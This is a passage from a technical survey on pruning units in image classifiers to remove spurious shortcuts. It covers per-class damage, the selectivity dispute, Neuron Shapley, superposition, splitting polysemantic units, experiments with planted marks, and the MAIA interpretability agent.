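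Damage to one class shows more clearly in overall accuracy when there are fewer classes. If one class loses 50 points of accuracy, the average falls by 5 points with ten equally large classes and by 25 with two. In the skin images that Nauta and colleagues counted, 11.5% of the lesions are malignant, so a classifier that missed an additional half of them would lose 5.7 points of overall accuracy. That drop would be noticeable but would give little idea of how dangerous the classifier had become.

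Pruning for compression can also cause uneven damage. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruning hardly changed overall accuracy, but the images it affected most were harder for both networks and people to classify. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes the losses in this literature as concentrated on rare and difficult cases. Minority groups are rare by definition, so cutting units could hurt them by reducing the network's capacity, even if those units had nothing to do with the shortcut.

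The damage to one class can also feed on itself. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs*, studied a procedure that repeatedly removes the filters with the lowest relevance and then recomputes the scores. When a class starts to fail, less relevance flows back from its output, so the filters that support it fall in the ranking and are more likely to go next. To catch this early, Yasui and colleagues monitor the harmonic mean of the class accuracies,

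A = C / Σ (1 / A_c)

where C is the number of classes. It falls to zero if any class does. With two classes at 100% and 80%, it is 89%, slightly below the ordinary average of 90%. If the harmonic mean falls after a cut, the procedure halves the number of filters it removes, and as a last resort it tests candidates one by one.

The harmonic mean is less sensitive to a drop in one class when there are many classes. If 365 classes all start at 53% and one falls to 5%, the ordinary average drops to 52.9% and the harmonic mean to 51.6%. Anyone pruning a network with hundreds of classes should therefore also check the lowest class accuracy or the largest loss in any class.

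### The dispute over class-selective units

These results seem to conflict with those of Morcos and colleagues, who asked whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

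Morcos and colleagues then cut units one at a time and measured the effect on the network's loss over the whole test set. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so cutting more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

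Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) got a similar result in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting non-selective units significantly reduced it. But they didn't consider the selective units useless, since networks with both kinds performed better.

Most of the conflict comes from how the two papers measured damage. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy, but found that removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. Suppose removing one unit lowers a single class's accuracy by 50 points, and removing another lowers the accuracy of each of 365 classes by one point. Removing the second unit lowers overall accuracy about seven times as much (1.0 points against 0.14), but removing the first does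 50 times as much damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues' per-class measure is therefore the better one for someone worried about a class collapsing, because the measure that Morcos and colleagues used can't detect it.

A unit's selectivity still doesn't reliably predict which class will be hurt most by ablating it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from the unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for only 38% of units, though that is far better than chance with 365 classes.

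The disagreement also concerns overall accuracy. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, attribute this part of it to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are pooled. Early layers contain general features that all later layers depend on, so their units are unselective but removing them does a lot of damage. Later layers contain selective units that often duplicate one another. Comparing units across the whole network therefore makes selectivity look useless or harmful. When Amjad and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units within one layer, removing those with the most information about the class usually did more damage than removing random ones, at least in networks that set negative activations to zero.

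Simpson's paradox can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer separately and found no positive relationship. Two other differences between the studies may explain the rest of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time, which underestimates the importance of units with duplicates, whereas Amjad and colleagues removed many together. Morcos and colleagues also trained their convolutional networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained that way.

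Layer depth also matters. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos and colleagues (2023) cut progressively more channels from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Cutting the most selective channels did less damage than cutting random ones in the early and middle parts of the network, but more in the last part. Bau and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues obtained their most striking results in the last convolutional layer, near where most pruning against shortcuts takes place.

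Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised a more basic objection to ablation. Cutting a unit shows what happens to a network that trained with the unit in place, and can't show whether the network needed such a unit to begin with. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

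A negative α discourages selective units. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best setting lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a negative α could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy, to about 25% at the strongest setting on Tiny ImageNet.

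A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into combinations of units. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Near the output, class information apparently remained available along directions that no longer aligned with single units.

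This is consistent with the ablation results, because a network may be able to work without selective units and still depend on them if training produced them. But the experiment undermines any general claim that a class or shortcut must be stored in a few units. Two networks with similar accuracy can store it very differently, so a list of ten units that works for one is weak evidence about the other.

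The dispute was also about selectivity for classes, whereas pruning against shortcuts targets units that respond to particular features. Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for features. A unit that responds only to snow has low class selectivity if it responds in dozens of scene classes.

Amjad and colleagues had to cut about 250 of the 500 units in the fourth hidden layer of one network to destroy its ability to classify, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. If a shortcut is stored as redundantly, cutting a small set of units that can carry it may not remove it.

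### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, designed a score that takes such interactions into account. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group fairly among its members. Let N be the set of all n units and V(S) the network's performance when only the units in S are working. The value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

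where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Put differently, one adds the units in a random order, records how much performance changes when unit i arrives, and averages over all orders.

Two duplicate units show how the Shapley value differs from the result of removing one unit at a time. Suppose accuracy is 90% with at least one of them working and 50% with neither. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time test gives both a value of zero. The Shapley value instead averages what each unit adds when units are added in random order. Each duplicate comes before the other half the time and adds 40 points, and otherwise adds nothing, so its value is 20 points. Ghorbani and Zou show that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing performance among units that gives useless units nothing,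 gives interchangeable units the same value, and adds up correctly across different measures of performance.

Ghorbani and Zou fix the output of each removed unit at its average over validation images, so that later layers still receive a typical signal. Computing a unit's value exactly is impossible for a large network because the number of sets doubles with each additional unit. They therefore sample random orders for removing units, skip the calculation once too few units remain for the network to work, and focus the sampling on units near the cutoff for the top 100. Scoring the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

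Accuracy depended on even fewer filters than in the experiments of Bau and colleagues. Removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Many of the top filters were in early layers and responded to simple properties such as colour or stripes, which fits Amjad and colleagues' explanation.

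To find filters specific to one class, Ghorbani and Zou set V to the share of that class's images that the network recognised, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top ten filters for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. When the filters were chosen by neuron conductance, a score based on gradients, accuracy fell to 64% and 40%. Each class had only 25 test images, so 8% means two images, but the differences between the methods are too large for a few images to explain.

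The experiment closest to repairing a shortcut used a gender classifier. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a compact network with 2,976 filters, on the celebrity portraits of CelebA, where it reached 98.0% accuracy. On PPB, a set of faces balanced across gender and skin colour, it classified only 54.7% of Black women correctly. They used accuracy on half of PPB as V and removed the filters with the most negative values, which were lowering accuracy. On the other half, accuracy rose to 81.9% for Black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% on average. Accuracy on CelebA fell only slightly.

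Neuron conductance did worse on the same task. It raised the average to 88.7% and needed 105 cuts, many more than Neuron Shapley.

This is good evidence that cutting units without retraining can help a group that a classifier serves badly. Accuracy on men probably fell somewhat, though. If the four groups were equal in size, the 27.2-point gain for Black women would by itself account for the entire 6.8-point rise in the average, and white women also improved substantially. The method also required labelled faces from the groups it was meant to help, and Ghorbani and Zou don't compare it with retraining the last layer on those same faces. Nor did they identify a particular shortcut. The harmful filters may have responded to hairstyle, lighting or skin colour, and we can't tell which from the improvement alone.

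### When the most important units are the spurious ones

Except for the gender repair, these experiments chose units because removing them lowered accuracy, so they show roughly the most damage that removing a given number of units can do to a class. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, removing ten greedily chosen units lowered a class's accuracy by more than 40 points, while removing ten random units had almost no effect. Someone removing a shortcut chooses units for another reason, such as their response to a colour patch, and the loss in accuracy could fall anywhere between those extremes. The collapse of "ski resort" therefore doesn't imply that removing 20 patch units would destroy the class "benign".

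The loss of accuracy approaches the worst case when the classifier relies heavily on the shortcut. Suppose someone decides that snow is a spurious feature of ski resorts, since a resort is still a ski resort in July. The snow unit is one of the four that matter most to the class, and the other three, which detect houses, trees and mountains, are open to the same objection. Removing all four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Whether this counts as damage or repair depends on which features one considers legitimate, and one can't determine that from the accuracy figure.

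Accuracy on "ski resort" would also make the repair look worse than it is, since most photographs of ski resorts show snow. The benefit would appear mainly in other classes, on snowy scenes that the network had misclassified as ski resorts.

Ghorbani and Zou found a clearer case in the class "dumbbell". One of its most important filters responded to dumbbell shapes, and another responded to people with visible arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. The arms are a spurious feature, but a ranking by harm puts both filters near the top. Ghorbani and Zou don't report the effect of removing only the arms filter, so we don't know how much the class depended on it.

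The rule used to select units can also fail to distinguish the two kinds. In *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, Gong, Yang and Tang (2025) deliberately make a network forget a class, for instance after a request to delete personal data. They weaken the channels with the highest activation contrast, computed here between the unwanted class and all other classes. In networks trained to keep their filters dissimilar, this erased the class with little loss on the others.

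When a spurious feature and a class nearly coincide, their contrasts pick nearly the same units. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background. A unit that outputs 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird therefore has a contrast of 0.84 for water, while a unit that responds only to water has a contrast of 1. A rule that cuts every unit with a contrast above 0.8 would remove both, and the classifier would lose information about the bird as well as the background. Comparing only images of the same class, as with the skin images earlier, spares the bird unit but not a polysemantic unit that responds to both the bird and the water.

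## The mathematics of cutting units that carry several features

How much of the bird and water features a cut removes depends on how the network distributes them over its units. Linear algebra can describe this relationship exactly.

### Features as directions, cuts as deleted axes

Take a layer with n units and write their activations on an image as a vector a. Assume that each feature adds its own pattern of activation:

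a = c + s·v + t·u + …

Here v is the pattern for the spurious feature and s is how strongly the image shows it. The core feature has pattern u and strength t, and c is a constant. We scale each pattern to length 1, so Σ vᵢ² = 1 and Σ uᵢ² = 1. Each pattern is then a direction in activation space, each unit is an axis, and vᵢ is unit i's response to the spurious feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also treat features as directions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and consider this well supported but not self-evident. Dividing a layer's vector of activation contrasts by its length gives an estimate of v.

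Zeroing a set S of units sets the entries of v in S to zero and leaves the others alone. The squared length of what remains, v′, is

‖v′‖² = Σ vᵢ² (over units not in S) = 1 − Σ vᵢ² (over units in S)

The same cut leaves 1 − Σ uᵢ² of the core direction, again summing over S. These are shares of squared length. If 10% of the squared length remains, the remaining length is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 of the original, so the feature still moves the activations about a third as far as before.

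Suppose a layer has 512 units, and 20 of them hold 90% of the squared length of the spurious direction v. Cutting those 20 units removes 3.9% of the layer and 90% of v's squared length. A core direction spread evenly over all 512 units would lose only 3.9% of its squared length, but one concentrated in the same 20 units would lose much more.

If v is spread evenly instead, each unit holds 1/512 of its squared length. Removing 90% of it takes 461 units, because 0.9 × 512 = 460.8. An evenly spread core direction then loses 461/512 of its squared length, also about 90%. Choosing different units doesn't help, because every unit holds an equal share of both features.

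This can happen even when the two features aren't similar. In a layer with two units, let v = (0.71, 0.71) and u = (0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles. A later layer can read the core feature perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, because the spurious parts cancel. Cutting the second unit turns both directions into (0.71, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them. Projecting out v, as Anders and colleagues do, would have left u intact. Retraining the last layer could also have found the weights 1 and −1, which cancel the spurious feature without setting any weight to zero. Pruning is more limited than either method because it can only delete whole axes.

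### From the layer to the class score

The squared length measures how strongly the layer still responds to a feature, which, as with units A and B earlier, isn't the same as the effect on the decision. In the penultimate layer, raising s by one changes the score of a class by

Σ wᵢvᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight from unit i to the class. With two classes, w is the difference between their weights. A cut deletes some of the terms, and the terms can have opposite signs. Take four units with v = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and w = (0.1, 1.5, −1.0, 1.6). Their terms are 0.08, 0.60, −0.40 and 0.32, which add up to 0.60.

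| Units cut | Squared length of v removed | Remaining influence on the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 16% | 0 |
| 3 | 16% | 1.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 20% | −0.32 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 96% | 0.32 |

Cutting unit 2 cancels the feature's influence completely, although 84% of the feature remains in the layer. Cutting unit 3 makes the classifier rely more on the shortcut, because that unit was counteracting the others. Cutting units 2 and 4 reverses the influence, so water would count as evidence against "waterbird". Accuracy could then rise for waterbirds on land and fall for waterbirds on water.

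Deleting most of v limits the influence that remains. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that influence can't exceed the length of the remaining part of v times the length of the remaining weights. Removing 90% of v's squared length therefore limits it to 0.32 times the length of the remaining weights, for every class. Cancellation is less reliable in a classifier with many classes, because each class has its own weights and a cut that cancels the influence on one class's score may leave it in another's.

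A network can also carry a feature without using it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures of clothing in ten colours. A linear classifier could read the colours from the network's activations even when they were random and useless for the task. Many units may therefore respond to a colour even if the network doesn't rely on it, and cutting them all could reduce accuracy for no benefit.

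### Superposition

The most influential explanation of why unrelated features share units is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature xᵢ is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where x′ᵢ is the model's reconstruction of xᵢ and Iᵢ is the feature's importance.

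Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network stores more features. The second is interference, which grows when two directions overlap, because one feature then looks like a weak version of the other. In a linear network, the interference always costs too much for extra features to be worthwhile, so the network stores only the most important features, one per dimension.

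The ReLU changes this when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Suppose two features share one dimension h, and the first raises it while the second lowers it. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, unless both are active and partly cancel. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are active in only 0.5% of the cases where either is. If each is active half the time, this rises to 33%. Sharing a dimension therefore causes much less interference when the features are sparse.

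To study units as such, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gives its axes a special role. They then trained networks with ten features of decreasing importance and five units. Whether a feature got its own unit depended on its importance and on how often features were active:

| How often each feature is active | Features with their own unit | Features that share units |
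|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | All that the network stores | None |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 3 in two units |
| 15% | 2 | 5 in three units |
| 12% | 1 | 6 in four units |
| 5% to 8% | None | 8 in five units |
| 4% or less | None | Each feature uses two units |

In the last row, five units form ten pairs, enough for each of the ten features to have its own. Removing one feature completely means cutting both of its units. Six other features then lose one of their two units, and three are unharmed. Each remaining unit is now the only one left for two of the six damaged features, so those two can be confused with each other.

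*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this competition as an allocation of capacity. Each feature receives between zero and one dimension, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. Many features get either a full dimension or nothing, depending on their importance.

By this logic, a shortcut that is both common and useful in training is a good candidate for its own units. About 26% of the Waterbirds training images have a water background, and 41% of the skin images that Nauta and colleagues counted have a colour patch. A watermark on a few images would be more likely to share units with other features. But the thresholds in the table are for ten artificial features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks. A network may also represent water as several features, such as waves, reflections and a horizon, each rarer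 than water as a whole.

Shortcuts also differ from the features in these experiments because they are correlated with core features. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, training tended to store them at right angles. With too little room for that, it placed them side by side, and with still less room it merged them into one direction, (a + b)/√2. If a network has merged bird and water in this way, no cut can separate them, because the layer no longer represents the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also finds that the arrangement of features related to months matches how often they occur together.

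If real classifiers behave similarly, water may share a unit with a feature that rarely appears near it. Cutting the unit would then damage a class unrelated to the shortcut, and someone who checks only the bird classes would miss the damage. Storing the features at right angles does not prevent this, as the two-unit example showed.

Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the axes makes units respond to several features, even when there are enough units for all of them. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), random starting weights may also align two features with one unit, and training then reinforces the overlap. Widening a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that its units will respond to fewer features.

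Shi and colleagues also report that superposition depends on the ReLU. As two features sharing one dimension become sparser, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each. The class scores are a linear readout of the penultimate layer, so results from the toy networks may apply better to earlier layers than to the penultimate layer, which researchers prune most often.

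### Splitting a mixed unit by its inputs

If a unit responds to two features, different units in the layer below probably activate it in each case. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this to split one unit into several "virtual" units. They take the 100 images that activate unit k most and compute, for each image, how much every unit i in the layer below contributed:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

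A lower unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient of Aₖ. The list of contributions for each image describes the part of the circuit that activated the unit. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts these lists into a chosen number of groups, and the centre of each group defines a virtual unit. For a new image, one computes its list and assigns it to the nearest centre.

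Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the penultimate layers of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. One unit's images split into lipstick and boar, and another's into printed letters and orcas. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 units seemed clearly polysemantic. To judge the groups, they cropped each image to the region relevant to the unit and measured the crops' visual similarity with a separate model, CLIP. Grouping by contributions gave groups of more similar images than grouping by the activations of the whole layer, which also reflect unrelated objects in the image.

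However, CLIP is imperfect at telling features apart. It separated dog ears from toy windmills in one unit that seemed to respond to triangular shapes in general. The number of groups is also fixed in advance, so a unit with three features doesn't split properly when that number is two.

The obvious way to use this for pruning would be to zero a unit only on images where the spurious circuit activates it. A unit that responds to both lipstick and boar could then lose only its response to lipstick. Dreyer and colleagues mention model correction only as future work. Shortcuts pose a particular problem for it, because a waterbird on water may activate both circuits, but the method assigns the image to one of them. If the two features nearly always occur together in the reference images, the clustering may not find two groups.

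A method by Hesse and colleagues, summarised in *Spectral Superposition*, goes further and replaces a mixed channel with several real ones, each driven by a different pattern of activity in the layer below. One could then cut the unwanted channel in the ordinary way. *SPADE* instead prunes connections separately for each input, keeping those most relevant to the prediction. This also disentangles mixed units, but it is meant to explain predictions, not change them.

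### Where networks store a shortcut

The case for pruning individual units is strongest if training puts core and spurious features in different units. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found this separation in small networks trained on strings of +1s and −1s. The label was a function of one set of positions, and the spurious feature was a simpler function of another set. Late in training, some units had large weights on the core positions and others on the spurious ones. On image datasets, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and very few units had large weights both times.

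The image result shows that two readouts can rely on different units, but a unit with a small weight in one readout may still respond to the feature that readout predicts, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that the two features are completely separate in their artificial data, and that it would be hard to prove that the two sets of units remain disjoint.

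Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the units' responses more directly and found extensive mixing. Each of their images joined a handwritten digit, the shortcut, to a photograph, which determined the label. They swapped one half at a time for the same half of another image and measured how much each channel changed. The core share of a channel is

core effect / (core effect + spurious effect)

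averaged over images. Across 512 channels, many had a core share near 50%. Cutting such a channel removes about as much response to the photograph as to the digit. Single positions within a channel were often close to 0% or 100%, however, so the same channel responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another. Average pooling, which reduces each channel to one number before the last layer, then mixed the two.

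Retraining the last layer raised the core features' share of the predictions only from 69.9% to 81.6%. When Chew and Wang replaced the average over positions with a learned weighting, that share rose to 95.2%, so a whole channel may be too coarse a unit to prune.

Theory explains how both outcomes might arise. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network with one hidden layer. The label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, and a third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but the minority examples. They prove that if the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d, where d is the number of inputs, the shortcut dominates every unit. The network then gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong, even with enough data to learn the label if the shortcut were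 absent. Pruning can't repair such a network, because cutting every unit that carries the shortcut would remove all the units.

When the minority share was larger, their simulations instead produced separate core and spurious units, as Qiu and colleagues had found. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove only an idealised version of this case, for a single unit. The theorem also concerns networks trained from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifiers learned core features even without minority examples, probably because they were pretrained on ImageNet.

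*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) assumes in its theory that the class score is the sum of the outputs of a core subnetwork and one subnetwork for each shortcut, so its results can't be evidence that real networks separate features in this way.

The division also depends on how the network is trained. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) sorted units by whether they responded more to the class or to the spurious feature. In two networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step), 55.4% of units in one and 85.9% in the other responded more to the class.

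Some units matter for minority groups without carrying the shortcut. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) zeroed up to three channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, choosing those with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by as much as 11.96 points on a minority group, but by at most 2.15 points on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, so these channels seem to have memorised particular training images. Cutting them removes memorised exceptions to the shortcut but leaves the shortcut in place.

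No theorem gives the spread of a particular shortcut in a particular network, so one has to measure it. A convenient summary is the effective number of units,

N = 1 / Σ vᵢ⁴

which is 512 for a direction spread evenly over 512 units and 20 for one spread evenly over 20. If 20 units share 90% of the squared length equally and the other 492 share the rest, N is about 25. With few images, noise in the contrasts adds a little to every unit and can make a concentrated shortcut look more spread out than it is. A small N also says nothing about what else those units carry. That requires an estimate of the core direction u, and the share of it that the cut would remove.

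## Experiments with artificially planted shortcuts

When a shortcut occurs naturally in the training data, nobody knows how well the network would have performed without it, so it's hard to tell how much of the problem pruning has solved. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut themselves. They add a mark to the training images, train a network on them, and prune units to see whether the mark stops influencing the network's predictions.

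### The design

The mark predicts the label in training but not in testing. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), for example, the measure of success against a Clever Hans effect is accuracy on a test set in which the artifact is no longer correlated with the label. Because the experimenter also has the images without the mark, a natural measure of success is the share of the lost accuracy that the cut restores:

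share restored = (A_cut − A_before) / (A_clean − A_before)

Here A_before and A_cut are the accuracy before and after the cut on images with a misleading mark, and A_clean is the intact network's accuracy on images without the mark. The share is 0 if the cut changes nothing and 1 if the mark no longer lowers accuracy.

The rest of the network and the test images stay the same, so any change in accuracy is caused by the pruning. The change may still be unrelated to the shortcut, since removing neurons can also shift the boundary between classes. A convincing experiment therefore needs a control that prunes other neurons.

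### Cutting units by their captions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes an experiment with class names written on images. The training set had 1,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, and half of these images had the correct class name in the top-left corner. The experimenters trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and held out 10% of the training images for validation. Each of the 1,000 test images had a randomly chosen class name, which was usually wrong.

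The network classified 58.8% of these test images correctly, compared with 69.9% without the text. The text lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, which suggests that the network relied only moderately on the shortcut. If the names were spread evenly over the ten classes, a network that always predicted the class named in the text would have scored about 10%. A network that did this on 18.5% of the images, and had its usual accuracy on the rest, would have scored 58.8%.

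MILAN then captioned 1,024 units, from the first convolutional layer to the last, and 300 of the captions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The experimenters removed each of these units individually and measured how much validation accuracy fell. They then removed the units cumulatively, starting with those whose individual removal had reduced accuracy least.

| Units cut | Accuracy with random names | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
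|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 0% |
| 8 text units | 61.9% | 28% |
| 13 text units | 63.7% | 44% |
| Units of any kind, ranked the same way | less than 59.8% | less than 9% |

Cutting 13 text units gave the largest gain, 4.9 points, but choosing that number required the misleading test images. The 8 cuts chosen with ordinary validation images gained 3.1 points, so 28% is the fairer estimate of what the method achieves in practice. These gains are a net 49 and 31 more test images classified correctly by a single trained network, and another training run could give noticeably different figures.

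For the control in the last row, the experimenters ranked all 1,024 units by the same one-at-a-time test, ignoring their captions. Cutting units in that order gained less than one point, so the ranking alone doesn't explain the improvement, and the captions must have helped. It is unknown whether captions are a better guide than activation contrast, which the experimenters could easily have computed by comparing activations on the same images with and without text.

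The published figures also pool all ten classes, so they could hide a loss in one of them. No test image required the network to read text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that muting the components that respond to writing in a pretrained model reduces its ability to read, which is often useful in such a model.

### Why cutting more text units did not help

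Accuracy on the misleading test images peaked when 13 of the 300 units that responded to text were cut, then declined as more were cut. Most of the names in those images were wrong, so reading them could hardly have helped, and the later cuts must have damaged something else. Many of the text units probably also carried information about the objects, and zeroing so many units may have fed unusual values to later layers.

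A unit with a caption about text could be polysemantic, because the caption describes only its strongest responses. A unit in an early layer that responds to thin, high-contrast strokes might respond most to letters, and more weakly to whiskers or the spokes of a wheel. Even an artifact unrelated to the task can overlap with natural features. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) describes a network trained on bird images with a planted green box. Images without the box still varied along the direction in activation space that represented the box, so that direction also carried other information.

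Some of the 300 units may also have responded to text without affecting the prediction much, like unit A in the earlier example. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) describes a similar case in a network that reconstructs images. Some neurons responded selectively to speckle, a grainy noise, but restoring their normal activations didn't improve the reconstruction.

The number 13 also depends on the order of the cuts. The units that the network relied on most to read the names tend to come last in this order. By the time the procedure reached them, it might already have cut dozens of units that also helped to recognise objects. The experiment therefore doesn't show that only 13 text units were worth cutting, and a different 13 might have restored more accuracy.

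Choosing components by their measured effect has worked better elsewhere. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) used only ten pairs of images, with and without a planted blue square, to choose 25 components, about 1% of the network. Removing them raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%, compared with 89% on images without it. However, the effect of a blue square may be easier to remove than that of ten different words, so the selection method may not explain the whole difference.

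Language models show the same pattern of improvement followed by damage. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) compares contaminated models, which were deliberately trained on test questions, with clean models that had never seen them. The shortcut here is memorised answers, so a successful repair should lower the contaminated model's score to the level of the clean model. Replacing the activations of about 5,000 neurons (patching) did this with little effect on the clean model. Those neurons made up 1.4% of one model and 1.1% of another. Once the number of patched neurons reached 20,000, accuracy began to fall in both the contaminated and the clean models.

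### An agent that tests each unit

A caption based on a unit's strongest responses can't show whether the unit would still respond to a dog if the background changed. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system built to investigate such questions. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to write and run small programs. These programs can retrieve the images that activate a unit most, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones, and measure the unit's response. MAIA then revises its hypothesis about the unit and tests it again.

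Rott Shaham and colleagues applied MAIA to a ResNet-18 trained on Spawrious, a dataset of computer-generated images of four dog breeds. In the training set, each breed usually appears on a particular background, such as snow or desert, and these pairings change in the test set. This shortcut is also artificial, but it fills the background rather than a corner of the image.

Rott Shaham and colleagues first reduced the 512 units in the final layer to 50 by fitting a linear classifier with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of less useful units to exactly zero. MAIA then examined each of the 50 and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to only one breed and to do so across different backgrounds. Finally, the researchers fitted a new linear layer to the 22 units, using validation images with the same biased pairings as the training set.

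| Units kept | How they were chosen | Images used to fit the last layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Original network | Biased | 73.1% |
| 50 | L1 penalty | Biased | 77.9% |
| 22 | L1 penalty | Biased | 75.7% |
| 22 | At random from the 50 | Biased | 70.5% on average |
| 23 | MILAN captions | Biased | 78.6% |
| 23 | GPT-4V captions | Biased | 69.0% |
| 22 | MAIA | Biased | 83.7% |
| 147 (median) | L1 penalty | Balanced | 83.0% |
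| 22 | L1 penalty | Balanced | 86.5% |

MAIA's selection improved on the original network by 10.6 points, but 4.8 of those came from reducing the number of units to 50, before MAIA had examined any. Having fewer units doesn't explain the rest, because the other sets of 22 or 23 units did worse when fitted to the same biased images. MAIA's set beat the average random set by 13.2 points, more than twice the reported spread of 5 points.

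The two rows for captions show that choosing units from their top images alone is risky. MILAN and GPT-4V captioned the same 50 units, and the researchers used each set of captions to choose 23 to keep, but the resulting accuracies differed by 9.6 points. Selection based on the GPT-4V captions gave slightly lower accuracy than random selection. MAIA also uses GPT-4V, so its ability to run experiments evidently made a large difference.

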